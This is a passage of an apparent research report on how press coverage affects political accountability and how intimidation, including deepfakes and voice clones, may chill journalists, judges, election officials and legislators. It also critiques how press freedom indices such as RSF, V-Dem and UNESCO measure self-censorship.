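Politicians may also behave differently when newspapers still exist but rarely write about them. Energetic politicians make more news, so comparing politicians by how much coverage they get would not show whether coverage changes their behavior. *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (Snyder and Strömberg, 2008) instead uses differences in how well congressional districts match newspaper markets. Newspapers serve the area around a city, while district boundaries follow population rules and political bargaining, so some districts fit one newspaper's market well and others are spread across several.

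They measured the fit by asking what share of each newspaper's readers live in the district, and averaging this across all the papers sold there according to their share of sales:

congruence = sum over newspapers of (share of local sales × share of the paper's readers who live in the district)

Congruence is 1 if all the newspapers sold in a district sell only there, and close to 0 if they sell almost entirely elsewhere. In north-western Missouri, for example, 93 per cent of the St. Joseph News-Press's readers lived in the local district, so it had good reason to write about that district's representative. Only 18 per cent of the Kansas City Star's readers lived there, although people in the southern part of the district mostly read the Star.

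A typical newspaper ran about 100 articles a year about a representative. Snyder and Strömberg counted articles in 161 newspapers and found that a paper with all its readers in the district ran about 50 more than one with almost none. They then traced the consequences as congruence goes from 0 to 1:

- Voters were more likely to be able to name a candidate. The difference was about as large as the one between people who had only been to grade school and people who had some college education.
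- Representatives appeared as witnesses before congressional committees 46 per cent more often, which is about 1.5 more appearances in each two-year Congress. They do this partly to win money for their districts.
- The gap between how Democrats and Republicans voted was about 25 per cent smaller.
- Federal spending per person was about 10 per cent higher.

The evidence that coverage affected representatives' committee assignments was weak. The spending result also shrank to between 3 and 5 per cent when Snyder and Strömberg looked only at counties whose congruence changed because of redistricting. They think this is because budgets change slowly. More federal money for one district may mean less for another, so extra spending is better evidence of a representative's effort than of a gain to the country.

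A check of general political knowledge found that people in congruent districts were no better at naming their senators or saying which party controlled the House. This suggests that the newspapers made the difference, rather than a keener interest in politics.

A change in congruence from 0 to 1 is also much larger than would occur in most districts. The standard deviation of congruence between districts was 0.24, and a difference of that size is associated with about 10 per cent more witness appearances and 2.4 per cent more spending.

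Myers (2025), in *Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures*, found similar effects at the state level, using nearly a million articles from 272 newspapers. A one-standard-deviation increase in congruence was associated with legislators missing 8 per cent fewer votes and sponsoring about 7 per cent more bills. But the electoral advantage of sitting legislators also grew by about a quarter, perhaps because press coverage makes them better known than their challengers.

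### Why a closure is a poor stand-in for self-censorship

Self-censorship removes less coverage than a newspaper closure does, but the losses are concentrated in the stories that matter most. They are also much harder to see. Residents know when their newspaper has closed, and lenders can take that into account. When a reporter drops an article about the deputy mayor, the people most likely to notice are those who wanted it dropped, so the town's bond yields might not move even if the mayor's office became less careful with money.

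How much reporting the public loses depends on which reporters censor themselves. Suppose 100 reporters write 1,000 sensitive stories a year, and 20 of the reporters each drop a fifth of theirs out of fear. If every reporter writes ten, those 20 drop two each, and the public loses 40 stories, or 4 per cent. But if those 20 produce half of all the sensitive stories, they write 25 each and drop five each, and the public loses 100 stories, or 10 per cent. A survey of how many reporters censor themselves would find 20 per cent in both cases.

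The loss is the share of sensitive stories that the frightened reporters write, multiplied by the share of those that they drop:

| Share of all sensitive stories written by the 20 reporters | They drop a fifth | They drop half | They drop all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (work evenly spread) | 4% | 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 16% | 40% | 80% |

The lower rows are probably more realistic, because powerful people have the most reason to attack the reporters who write about them most. Researchers could check this by using an archive to calculate what share of articles on sensitive subjects the busiest fifth of reporters wrote, though missing bylines would make the result less reliable.

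Stories also differ in value. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 stories expose serious wrongdoing, and the 20 reporters write 40 of those. If the 100 stories they drop include 20 of those 40, because these are the most dangerous, total output still falls by 10 per cent, but the public loses 40 per cent of the stories that expose serious wrongdoing.

Gao and colleagues describe a case that shows how much can depend on one investigation. Bell, a poor suburb of Los Angeles with about 37,000 residents, lost its local newspaper in the late 1990s. The town manager's salary rose from $72,000 in 1993 to $787,637 by 2010. Residents had tried and failed to interest the media. In July 2010 reporters at the Los Angeles Times investigated, and two months later the district attorney charged eight officials, alleging that they had stolen $5.5 million. If somebody had frightened those reporters off, the newspaper's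 annual article count would have been almost the same.

Scaling down the closure results is probably a poor way to estimate the cost of self-censorship. If a closure costs $650,000 per bond issue and self-censorship removes 10 per cent of sensitive stories, scaling gives a cost of $65,000. That assumes every story is worth the same and lenders notice when stories are missing, and neither is likely. Snyder and Strömberg's results are easier to apply because they compare more coverage with less, not coverage with none. On their figures, a loss of ten articles a year about a representative would be associated with about 2 per cent less federal spending. But most of the articles they counted were probably routine, and fear is unlikely to remove those.

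Researchers would do better to measure the cost where the intimidation happened. They could take several hundred dated attacks on reporters who cover local government and compare the price of public contracts in those towns with prices in similar towns in the years after each attack. They should look separately at towns with a single newspaper, where nobody else is likely to report the story.

### When people stop believing true reports

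Even if Wilk publishes her article about the invoices, the deputy mayor can point to the cloned recording instead of answering her. The benefit guilty people get from being able to call true evidence fake is called the liar's dividend. Impersonation and fabricated clips could increase it by discrediting a particular reporter or by making people doubt everything they see.

The manipulated video of Dinko Gruhonjić, which fooled established Serbian media, is some evidence for the first. For the second, GIJN's *The Rise of AI-Generated 'News' and Fake Journalists*, published in November 2026, argues that fabricated news could make the public less willing to believe real investigations. Its main example is a company that had bought dozens of real news publications and published stories under more than 50 fake author names. When the news site Futurism exposed this, the company admitted that the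 names were invented, deleted dozens of the profiles and went on publishing AI-generated stories. GIJN presents cases and experts' opinions but does not measure whether readers have become less willing to believe real investigations.

Other cases suggest that trust is less fragile. Hundreds of investors believed the fake advert featuring Gabriel Mellqvist long after deepfakes had become news. An attack can also draw attention to the reporting it was meant to stop, as the murder of Caruana Galizia did. Politicians called true reports lies long before AI, so the question is whether people believe such denials more often now that convincing fakes are possible.

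An experiment could measure how much a voice clone used to smear a reporter reduces belief in her work. Everyone would read the same true article about a town's overpriced contract. Beforehand, one group would see nothing about the reporter, a second would read a rumour that she takes bribes, a third would hear a recording in her cloned voice asking for one, and a fourth would hear the recording followed by the newspaper's correction. Suppose that 60 per cent of the first group believe the article, 54 per cent of the second, 48 per cent of the third and 55 per cent of the fourth. The rumour, which anyone could have spread without AI, would have lowered belief by six points and the recording by 12, so the voice clone would account for the other six. The correction would have restored seven points. The researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to detect a six-point difference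 reliably.

They should also show everyone a false article. Suppose belief in the true article falls from 60 to 50 per cent after the recording, and belief in the false one from 30 to 20. Readers would have become more suspicious of both articles but no worse at telling true from false. If only belief in the true article fell, the recording would have made readers worse at telling them apart. A third article, by a different reporter at the same paper, would show whether the recording also reduces belief in colleagues' work.

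Participants would hear the recording once, from a researcher, whereas Wilk's readers might hear it several times from people they know and might never see the correction.

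## Does intimidation also affect election officials, judges, legislators and human rights defenders?

If nobody reports on Dorota Wilk's invoices, the city's auditor may still find the overcharging, an opposition councillor may ask about it, or a judge may cancel the contract. The public loses more when a reporter withdraws if abuse also wears these officials down. Researchers have studied such officials mostly in the United States, and almost all the figures cover abuse in general, not abuse made with AI.

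Withdrawal takes a different form in each job:

| Group | What they check | What withdrawal would look like in data |
|---|---|---|
| Election officials | Who may vote, and whether the count is right | Resignations, especially before a term ends; few applicants |
| Judges | Whether governments and others obey the law | Recusals (stepping aside from a case), early retirement, changed rulings |
| Legislators | Ministers, budgets and new laws | Not standing again, missed votes, fewer questions on some subjects |
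| Human rights defenders | How police, armies and companies treat people | Complaints and lawsuits dropped or never filed |
| Auditors, ombudsmen and inspectors | Public spending, complaints and safety rules | Planned audits or visits that never happen |

Institutions record most of these events and their dates, but human rights defenders are an exception. Nobody keeps a list of defenders, and, like Wilk's third article, a complaint that a defender decides not to file leaves no trace.

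### Human rights defenders

In the UN Women survey of late 2025, Posetti and colleagues asked women human rights defenders and activists the same questions they asked women journalists. Both groups came from the same purposive sample, and 309 to 354 women in each group answered each question.

| Share who reported | Defenders and activists | Journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Online violence in the course of their work | 72% | 75% |
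| Abuse that involved AI, as far as they knew | 28% | 19% |
| Deepfakes or manipulated images | 8% | 5% |
| Offline harm linked to online violence | 44% | 42% |
| Censoring themselves on social media | 43% | 45% |
| Censoring themselves at work | 20% | 22% |
| Going to the police | 30% | 22% |
| Taking legal action | 19% | 14% |

Some women chose both professions, so the two columns overlap. All 641 women answered the question about online violence, and 354 counted as journalists and 349 as defenders, so at least 62 were both. The real number may be much higher. This overlap makes the groups look more alike than they are. For example, if 130 of the women who answered the AI question were both, and 31 of them said AI had been involved, then 30 of the other 184 journalists (16 per cent) and 56 of the other 179 defenders (31 per cent) would have said so. The gap would be 15 points instead of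 nine. Posetti and colleagues could settle this by publishing figures for women who chose only one profession.

Human rights defenders reported more AI-assisted abuse than journalists but no more self-censorship. This doesn't rule out that AI adds to the chilling effect, because the comparison is too imprecise to detect even a large effect. If AI-assisted abuse made a woman 20 percentage points more likely to censor herself, the defenders' nine points of extra exposure would raise their self-censorship rate by less than two points, while the standard error of the difference between the groups is almost four points.

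Police records would be a poor substitute for the survey. Seventy per cent of the defenders had not gone to the police, and of all the women surveyed who had, only a tenth said the authorities had brought charges. An activist in France told the researchers that the authorities dismissed her complaint without investigating, although she had compiled a solid file on a far-right campaign against her. Defenders may go to the police more often than journalists because the group includes lawyers, as Posetti and colleagues note.

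### Election officials

Election officials are the easiest group to follow, because every county or town must have someone in charge of its elections. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2024), a Washington think tank, and two researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, compiled a list of 18,644 chief local election officials in 6,290 jurisdictions across all 50 states. Parks (2025) reports in *Voting officials are leaving their jobs at the highest rate in decades* that turnover rose from 28 per cent in 2004 to 39 per cent in 2022 and 41 per cent in 2024. The 2024 figure means that about two in five of the officials who ran the 2020 election had left before the 2024 one. The count doesn't rely on questionnaires, so it has no survivorship bias.

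Threats can't explain the whole 13-point rise in turnover. Turnover was already growing before Donald Trump's false claims about the 2020 election made officials a target. It also rose in both politically competitive and uncompetitive areas, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Election Official Turnover Rates from 2000-2024*. The effect of threats should therefore be estimated by comparing 2024 turnover with the rate expected from the earlier trend, rather than with the 2004 rate.

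*Turning the Tide on Turnover*, by Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform, looks more closely at 11 western states between November 2020 and November 2025. It draws on official websites, election results, news articles and social media to establish who left and why. At least one chief election official left in 211 of 414 counties. About 76 per cent of the departures were voluntary, 13 per cent were due to term limits, and 5 per cent followed a lost election. In Arizona, California and Colorado, 27 of the 47 officials who had fixed terms and left for personal reasons did so before their terms ended. Resigning mid-term is a better sign of pressure than not running again, though "personal reasons" also covers illness and better jobs.

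Issue One also found that 80 per cent of counties with a close presidential result in 2020 had lost an official, compared with 40 per cent of those where the margin was over 50 points. This is what one would expect if hostility drives officials out, and it is consistent with the finding that turnover rose everywhere. But populous counties also had more turnover than small ones. If close counties tend to be populous, some of the 40-point gap reflects their size, and the published percentages don't separate the effect of size from that of a close result.

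Individual cases are just as hard to classify. Leslie Hoffman, a county recorder in Arizona, said that threats and harassment contributed to her decision to leave. Lisa Marra, an elections director also in Arizona, resigned from a workplace she called "physically and emotionally threatening" after the county's supervisors had illegally asked her to hand over ballots. Cathy Darling Allen, who had run elections in Shasta County, California, for nearly 20 years, retired with heart failure and wrote that she could not reduce her stress in the current environment. A researcher coding reasons for departure could list hers as health or intimidation.

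It is unclear how much scrutiny the public loses when these officials leave. Almost 60 per cent of the replacements had worked in elections before, Parks reports, and nearly nine in ten voters thought officials had run the 2024 election well. But the share of chief officials with at least six years in the post fell from 60 per cent in 2006 to 47 per cent in 2024, according to States Newsroom's *Turnover among election officials reaches new high, report finds* (2025). Who takes over also matters, and turnover figures alone do not show this. Darling Allen's first successor resigned for health reasons within a year, and the county then appointed a man who, according to Issue One, has embraced fringe theories associated with election denial.

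The newest survey of threats is the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, emailed 8,760 local officials in January and February 2026 and weighted the 834 replies by region and size of jurisdiction. Thirty-two per cent said they had experienced threats, harassment or abuse because of their job, with abuse defined widely enough to include "demeaning, derogatory, or offensive comments". Fourteen per cent reported threats, and 65 per cent of those had received one in person, so most of the threatened officials had faced at least one threat that wasn't AI-generated. The Brennan Center also asked officials about their use of AI and their worries about it, and 63 per cent were concerned that it would make their job more difficult or dangerous. It reported no figure for threats or abuse made with AI.

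The Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2025* (2025), the previous year's survey, put the share who had experienced threats, harassment or abuse at 38 per cent, from 858 replies. The fall since then is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance if the officials who replied were typical. But the published question sets no time limit, so the share can fall only if different people answer. Turnover of 41 per cent over four years is about 12 per cent a year. If officials left at that rate whether or not they had been abused, and their successors had not yet been abused, the share would drop from 38 to about 34 per cent in the nine months between the surveys, before counting anyone newly abused. If abused officials leave faster, it would drop further. The lower figure is therefore poor evidence that the job has become safer.

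### Judges

For federal judges, there is an official count of threats. The U.S. Marshals Service's *Protective Investigations* (2026) gives these totals for fiscal years, which start in October:

| Fiscal year | Threats to judges | Judges threatened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 403 | 302 |
| 2023 | 630 | 455 |
| 2024 | 509 | 379 |
| 2025 | 564 | 396 |
| 2026, to 15 June | 347 | 266 |

With about 2,600 active judges, 15 per cent received a threat in fiscal 2025. The table has no category for AI.

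Threats peaked in 2023. At the pace recorded up to mid-June, there would be about 490 in 2026, fewer than in 2025. But ABC News' *US judges reveal panic buttons, private security in chilling new reports* (2026) reports that "security incidents of significant concern", as measured by the federal courts' administrative agency, rose by 57 per cent in the year to September 2025 and were on course to rise again. The Marshals' count of threats rose by only 11 per cent over the same period. The two measures could both be right if threats have become more serious but not much more numerous. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Report Increased Security Needs Due to Rising Threats* (2026) reports that the number of judges who needed enhanced security because of high-profile cases rose from 67 in April 2025 to 93 in May 2026.

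The count also doesn't reflect the volume of threats, which AI would be most likely to increase. *Protecting Those Who Protect the Constitution* (Waldman, 2026) reports that one judge described more than 700 threatening phone calls after hearing an immigration case. The Marshals count a judge once for each investigation, so a single investigation covering all 700 calls would add one threat to the table. *NYU's Rule of Law Lab and Berkeley Judicial Institute Document Surging Threats* (NYU School of Law, 2026) includes a recommendation that the agencies collect and publish reliable data on threats, investigations and prosecutions.

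Researchers at New York University and Berkeley interviewed 34 federal judges about whether threats affect their decisions, and the Brennan Center interviewed 35 sitting and retired judges on the same question. One judge admitted considering a different ruling to avoid hostility that could endanger the judge's family, and agonised for nearly an hour before deciding as the law required. According to Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, nearly every sitting judge in the Brennan Center's study said threats had not swayed any ruling, although some had thought about leaving the bench. The two samples can't be added together because at least one judge, Esther Salas, whose son was murdered by a litigant in 2020, took part in both.

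These denials are weak evidence. Judges who admitted that they let intimidation affect a ruling would be admitting that they broke their oath, so the question is more sensitive for them than for reporters. Threats against colleagues can also make judges cautious. The ABA Journal's *Judges demand greater security amid escalating threats* reports that one federal judge had been hesitant to make rulings after such threats.

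Court records offer a better test of intimidation than news coverage does, because a reporter can drop a story without leaving a record, while a judge has to rule or step aside, and the court dates and files either decision. Many federal courts also assign cases at random, so judges in the same courthouse get similar cases. Researchers could measure how often judges rule against the government before and after a threat, then compare the change with that of colleagues who weren't threatened. They would have to pool many judges, because the yearly rate for a judge who hears 20 such cases and rules against the government in 40 per cent of them has a standard error of 11 percentage points, too large to detect anything but a huge change.

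Recusals and retirements are harder to interpret. Judges often step aside without giving a detailed reason, and federal judges, who serve for life, may choose when to retire based on their pension or who is president.

### Legislators

The widest survey is in the *New IPU report* (2026) from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments. It surveyed 519 members of parliament around the world and includes case studies of Argentina, Benin, Italy, Malaysia and the Netherlands. Seventy-one per cent said they had experienced violence from the public, online, offline or both. In the five countries, between 65 and 77 per cent reported online abuse. These figures combine abuse of every kind, so they can't show how much of it involved AI.

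The sampling was better than in the UN Women survey. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *When the public turns hostile*, the researchers drew 3,390 legislators at random for the global survey. If all 519 respondents came from that draw, however, only about 15 per cent replied, which could have reintroduced the selection bias that random sampling is meant to prevent. If legislators who had suffered abuse were twice as likely to reply as others, the 71 per cent of respondents who reported abuse would correspond to 55 per cent of all legislators.

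AI-made attacks on politicians are easy to find. The fake recording of the Slovak journalist Monika Todova was also an attack on the politician in it, Michal Šimečka, then a member of the European Parliament. He went on to win a seat in the Slovak parliament. The Grok images of January 2026 included some of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister. These cases show that politicians are targeted, and Šimečka's shows that a target can stay in politics, but neither shows whether politicians vote, speak or campaign differently after a deepfake.

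Parliaments publish the records needed to test whether intimidation affects legislators' work. Researchers could count missed votes and sponsored bills, as Myers did for American state legislators, in the months before and after an attack. Where parties tell their members how to vote, the subjects of speeches and written questions would reveal more than votes.

Candidate lists would show which legislators don't stand again. Suppose that 30 of 40 women legislators targeted with fake nudes stand at the next election (75 per cent), compared with 340 of 400 others (85 per cent). With only 40 targeted women, a ten-point gap could still be due to chance, so researchers would need to combine data from several parliaments. Candidate lists also can't show which women decided against standing for the first time because they saw what happened to those 40.

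### Auditors, ombudsmen and inspectors

Auditors, ombudsmen and inspectors check the things Wilk was checking, but the surveys of election officials, judges and legislators don't cover them. Issue One's count includes some county auditors because they also run elections in parts of the western United States, so we can learn little about auditing from their departures.

Researchers could study these jobs through the institutions' own records. Many audit offices publish annual plans, so the share of planned audits left unfinished could measure withdrawal. Ombudsmen report how many complaints they receive and investigate. A fall in complaints received might mean that citizens have become afraid, while a fall in the share investigated would more likely reflect pressure on the office or a smaller budget.

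Abuse may work differently against auditors because an audit usually appears in the name of an institution. An attacker who wants to discredit a newspaper investigation can fake the voice of the reporter who wrote it, but fewer people know who audited the waste contract. But an inspector who visits a factory alone and signs the report is as exposed as Wilk.

### Can the groups be compared?

The figures for defenders (72 per cent), legislators (71 per cent), election officials (32 per cent) and judges (15 per cent) aren't directly comparable, because the figure for judges covers one year and the figure for defenders covers a whole career. If a random 15 per cent of judges received a threat each year, 80 per cent would have received at least one after ten years. If attackers threatened the same judges every year, the share would stay at 15 per cent. The annual totals don't show which case is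 closer to the truth, although the Marshals could easily work it out.

Definitions matter just as much. The Marshals count threats that led to an investigation, while the Brennan Center's 32 per cent includes insults. Even surveys of the same profession can disagree. Issue One cites a 2024 Reed College survey in which about 30 per cent of election officials said they had received threats and nearly 70 per cent had experienced intimidation. Two years later, the Brennan Center's figure for threats was 14 per cent. In the Reed College survey, 22 per cent of officials said they would encourage their own children to enter the profession, down from 41 per cent in 2020. That drop is informative because election officials were asked the same question both times.

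Official records have another advantage over surveys of journalists because they still include people who have left. They don't show who had suffered abuse, but for election officials, researchers could combine them with survey answers. The Brennan Center already has a list of officials and, with their consent, could check each year whether the 834 who answered were still in their posts, without sending another questionnaire.

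At a turnover rate of 12 per cent a year, about 100 of the 834 officials would leave in the first year. If a third had suffered abuse and left at 1.5 times the rate of the others, researchers would need about 220 departures to detect the difference reliably, which would take a little over two years. Most countries have no comparable list of journalists. To measure what AI adds, the Brennan Center would also have to ask whether the abuse involved AI, and follow far more than 834 officials.

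## What can press freedom indices show?

Official records exist for a few professions in a few countries, and surveys include only the people who reply. Press freedom indices cover nearly the whole world every year, so people who want a single figure for fear among journalists often take it from one of them. The most repeated figure comes from UNESCO, which claims that self-censorship among journalists rose by 63 per cent between 2012 and 2024. That figure is based on experts' ratings of whole countries, not on journalists' accounts of their own work, and its size depends on the rating scale's arbitrary zero point.

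### The Reporters Without Borders index

RSF has published an index ranking countries by press freedom since 2002. Its definition of press freedom, as The Communication Initiative quotes it, covers producing news without political, economic, legal or social interference and "in the absence of threats to their physical and mental safety". Fake nudes and threatening messages therefore fall within the index's scope in principle.

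Each country gets a score from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most free. The score is the average of five equally weighted indicators.

| Indicator | What it covers | How AI-assisted abuse could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Respect for the media's independence, pressure from governments and parties | Politicians spread or encourage fakes |
| Economic | Pressure through money from governments, owners and advertisers | Hardly at all |
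| Legal | Censorship, lawsuits, access to information, impunity | Police ignore complaints about deepfakes |
| Sociocultural | Attacks on the press over gender, class, ethnicity or religion; taboo subjects | Sexist abuse becomes normal |
| Safety | Physical, psychological and professional harm | Threats, smears and published home addresses |

RSF's evidence comes from a tally of abuses against journalists and a questionnaire sent to press freedom specialists, such as journalists, researchers and human rights defenders. The tally affects the safety indicator, and the questionnaire answers affect all five indicators.

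The five indicators count equally, so a change in one changes the overall score by a fifth as much. If deepfakes and threats lowered a country's safety score by five points and nothing else changed, its overall score would fall by one point. Readers also cannot tell from a country's score whether any of the deepfakes on RSF's list affected it.

RSF (2026) reports that the average score in the 2026 edition of its index was the lowest ever. For the first time, more than half of all countries were in the two worst of its five categories, "difficult" and "very serious". The legal indicator fell most, dropping in more than 60 per cent of countries (GIJN, 2026). Norway ranked first for the tenth year running and Eritrea last for the third, according to UNRIC (2026), the UN's information centre for Western Europe. The United States fell seven places, to 64th.

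RSF's recommendations start with ending the criminalisation of journalism, including the misuse of national security laws and lawsuits meant to silence critics. This legal pressure could also explain self-censorship, so the record low is poor evidence that online abuse has made journalism harder. It isn't evidence that abuse has stayed the same, either, because the safety indicator could also have worsened, only by less, and a country whose police ignore complaints about deepfakes could lose points on the legal indicator. Anyone citing the index in an argument about abuse should at least use the safety score instead of the total.

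The "lowest ever" claim also compares scores from years when RSF used different methods. RSF's *Detailed methodology* (2007) describes a 50-question questionnaire that RSF sent to 15 partner organisations, its 130 correspondents and other specialists to score 169 nations. *World Press Freedom Index*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists the seven criteria RSF used from 2013 to 2021. In 2022 RSF replaced them with the present five indicators and moved the thresholds between categories. A difference between a country's 2021 and 2022 scores therefore reflects the change in method as well as any change in press freedom.

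RSF could link its scores from before and after the 2022 change of method by scoring one year with both methods. If a country got 72 on the old method and 65 on the new one, subtracting seven from its earlier scores would make them roughly comparable. Without such a correction, the decline since 2022 is more trustworthy than any comparison with earlier years.

One of the seven old criteria was "environment and self-censorship", so since 2022 no part of the RSF score has had self-censorship in its name. The loss is smaller than it sounds, because the old criterion combined self-censorship with the general environment for journalists and never gave a separate figure for either. Self-censorship can still influence the sociocultural indicator, which covers pressure on journalists to avoid certain subjects.

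### How V-Dem turns opinions into scores

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, has a separate score for self-censorship. According to V-Dem's *Methodology v16*, about 85 per cent of the experts who supply its ratings are academics, and most of the others work in the media or public affairs. About two-thirds of the experts are citizens or residents of the country they rate.

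The experts choose from fixed answers in V-Dem's codebook. The self-censorship question covers reporting on "issues that the government considers politically sensitive". The harassment question covers journalists whom the government or other powerful actors have "threatened with libel, arrested, imprisoned, beaten, or killed".

| Rating | Self-censorship | Harassment of journalists |
|---|---|---|
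| 0 | Complete | Nobody dares to offend powerful people |
| 1 | Common but incomplete | A few dare, but almost always suffer for it and have to stop |
| 2 | Only on a few highly sensitive issues | Some have to stop, others carry on for long periods |
| 3 | Little or none | Rare, and those responsible face punishment |
| 4 | (no such rating) | Never happens |

These questions fit a case like Dorota Wilk's badly. A national government is unlikely to consider a regional city's waste-collection contract politically sensitive. An expert who took the self-censorship question literally would leave the rating unchanged even if every regional reporter in the country stopped writing about local contracts after attacks with fake nudes. The examples of harassment don't include fake images or online abuse, and when an attack comes from an anonymous account, nobody knows whether a powerful person was behind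 it.

V-Dem's harassment scale has a big advantage over a count of attacks because it gives the worst rating to a country where nobody dares to offend the powerful. Such a country may have no attacks to count, so a count could give it the best rating. However, the scale mixes exposure to harassment with its consequences, since its middle answers depend on whether journalists have to stop working.

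Experts can agree about a country and still give it different ratings, because they disagree about what "common" means. V-Dem handles this with item response theory, a method that testing organisations use to estimate pupils' ability from exam questions of varying difficulty. It assumes that each country has a true level *z* in each year, which the experts perceive with some error. The chance that an expert gives a rating of *k* or lower is:

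P(rating ≤ *k*) = Φ(τ − β*z*)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, τ is the expert's personal cut-off between *k* and the next rating up, and β is the expert's reliability. Suppose a country has a true level of 0.8 and two experts each have a reliability of 1. A strict expert whose cut-off for a 3 is 1.5 has a 24 per cent chance of giving the country a 3, while a lenient expert whose cut-off is 0.5 has a 62 per cent chance.

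V-Dem uses all the ratings to estimate the countries' levels and the experts' cut-offs together. To tell whether a low rating reflects a strict expert or an unfree country, it has some experts rate several countries and asks experts to rate the same fictional countries. Experts whose ratings fit poorly with everyone else's get less weight.

The result is a continuous score with a range of uncertainty. Zero is roughly the average for all the countries and years in the data, so a country worse than average gets a negative score. V-Dem also publishes the scores converted back to the original 0-to-3 scale. It combines self-censorship, harassment and seven other ratings into a freedom of expression index that runs from 0 to 1. Our World in Data's *Freedom of expression index* (2025) republishes this index for a wider audience.

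### Where the 63 per cent comes from

UNESCO published the 63 per cent figure in *World Trends in Freedom of Expression and Media Development* (2025). A footnote in the data chapter, written by Aldo Magoga, names the variable as v2meslfcen, which is V-Dem's self-censorship rating. The world average fell from 0.80 in 2012 to 0.30 in 2024, and the figure is that fall of 0.50 divided by 0.80.

UNESCO describes the scale as running from 0, for great restrictions, to 3 or 4, for great freedom. Experts answer on that scale, but the figure can't be based on it, because the report's regional tables contain negative numbers. Magoga must have used the continuous version, where zero means about average.

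Percentage changes aren't meaningful on such a scale, just as they aren't for temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A fall from 10 to 5 degrees Celsius is a drop of 50 per cent, but in Fahrenheit the same fall is from 50 to 41, or 18 per cent. If V-Dem had added 1 to every score, nothing about any country would be different, but the world average would have fallen from 1.80 to 1.30, and UNESCO would have reported a fall of 28 per cent.

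The problem is clearer in the regional tables, where the report's "deterioration" is just the difference between the two scores, multiplied by 100. The last column below uses the method behind the worldwide figure instead.

| Region | 2012 | 2024 | "Deterioration" in the report | Fall as a percentage of the 2012 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.80 | 0.30 | 63% | 63% |
| Western Europe and North America | 2.11 | 1.59 | 51% | 24% |
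| Central and Eastern Europe | 0.76 | 0.38 | 38% | 50% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1.24 | 0.72 | 52% | 42% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 0.35 | −0.25 | 60% | about 170% |
| Africa | 0.61 | 0.26 | 35% | 57% |
| Arab States | −0.07 | −0.89 | 82% | no sensible value |

In the Arab States, where the score fell furthest, dividing by a negative number would make the decline look like an improvement of more than 1,000 per cent. The published regional percentages avoid this error, but they can't be compared with the worldwide figure of 63 per cent, which would be 50 per cent if calculated by the regional method.

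A higher score means less self-censorship, so a 63 per cent fall in this score would not mean a 63 per cent rise in self-censorship, even if the scale had a true zero. For example, if 80 of 100 journalists spoke freely in 2012 and 30 did in 2024, the number speaking freely would have fallen by 63 per cent, but the number censoring themselves would have risen from 20 to 70, or by 250 per cent.

UNESCO's text goes further, claiming that journalists and media outlets become about 4.83 percentage points more likely each year to avoid risky topics. The data don't measure how likely a journalist is to avoid a topic. The 4.83 is also 62.85 divided by 13, although 2012 to 2024 is only 12 years.

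The data support the conclusion that experts saw self-censorship get noticeably worse. Its average rating fell by half a unit on a scale where one unit is roughly a standard deviation. This was the largest fall among the nine ratings, both in percentage terms and by difference in score. The order of the others is less certain. The rating for harassment of journalists had the third-largest fall in percentage terms but the seventh-largest by difference in score. The tables also leave out V-Dem's uncertainty ranges.

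The Brussels Times' *Global decline in freedom of expression has UNESCO worried* distorted the 63 per cent figure further by applying it to online harassment as well as self-censorship, and by implying that the rise had happened since 2018–2021. A UNESCO statement that Prachatai, a Thai news site, published in 2026 put the growth in self-censorship at 69 per cent by the end of 2025. If UNESCO used the same method and starting value, the score had fallen by another 0.05, from 0.30 to 0.25. If the world average fell to −0.10, the same method would give an increase of 113 per cent.

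These numbers can't confirm the rise in self-censorship that the UN surveys found among women journalists, because V-Dem's experts rated how the press covers subjects that are sensitive for governments, while UN Women's respondents described how they had reacted to online violence.

### An index built from journalists' answers

The Worlds of Journalism Study, an academic network, compiles an index that scores countries from 0 to 100 on how safe journalists are. The index uses journalists' own answers to a survey of 30,890 journalists in 73 countries between 2021 and 2024. The only data from outside the survey are UNESCO's records of journalists killed from 2016 to 2024.

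| Dimension | Weight | What goes into it (share of the total score) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 50% | Killings (17.5%); worry about physical well-being (10%); arrests, sexual assault or harassment, other attacks (7.5% each) |
| Psychological | 25% | Worry about mental well-being (5%); hateful speech, public discrediting, legal action, stalking, other threats (4% each) |
| Digital | 12.5% | Surveillance, hacking or blocking of accounts (6.25% each) |
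| Financial | 12.5% | Fear of losing one's job, type of contract, share of income from journalism, hours, pay (2.5% each) |

Most of the questions are about how often something happened in the last five years. "Never" scores 100, "rarely" 75, "sometimes" 50, "often" 25 and "very often" 0. The researchers work out a score for each journalist and average the scores by country.

Hateful speech counts for 4 per cent of a country's score, so if every journalist there changed their answer from "sometimes" to "often" on that question, the score would fall by one point. Abuse aimed at fewer journalists would be even harder to detect. If 5 per cent of journalists went from "never" to "very often" for hateful speech, public discrediting and other threats, their own scores would each fall by 12 points, reflecting severe abuse, but the country's score would fall by only 0.6.

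Two questions come closer to AI-assisted abuse: whether others have used the journalist's byline for "fabricated or manipulated stories", and whether others have spread the journalist's personal information. The Worlds of Journalism Study left both out of the score because some national teams had not asked them, and reports the answers by country instead.

Changes over time are hard to interpret because each country's killings score depends on its rank among the others. If 40 of the 73 countries had no killings, they would all score 100 on this item, and the remaining 33 would be spread evenly from 97 down to 0. A country could therefore lose points because killings fell in another country.

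The safety questions can't yet show a trend because researchers asked them for the first time in this round. Many journalists also answered before image generators and voice cloning were widely available. The Worlds of Journalism Study's *WJS3 Report* (2025) cautions that answers reflect what journalists recall and perceive, not necessarily objective reality.

Answers to individual questions are more useful than the ranking. With about 420 respondents per country on average, and assuming answers typically vary by 30 points around the mean, comparing two rounds of the survey could reliably detect a change of about six points on the hateful speech question. That change would move a country's total score by a quarter of a point. But the answers measure exposure and worry, not self-censorship.

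### Could an index detect AI-assisted abuse?

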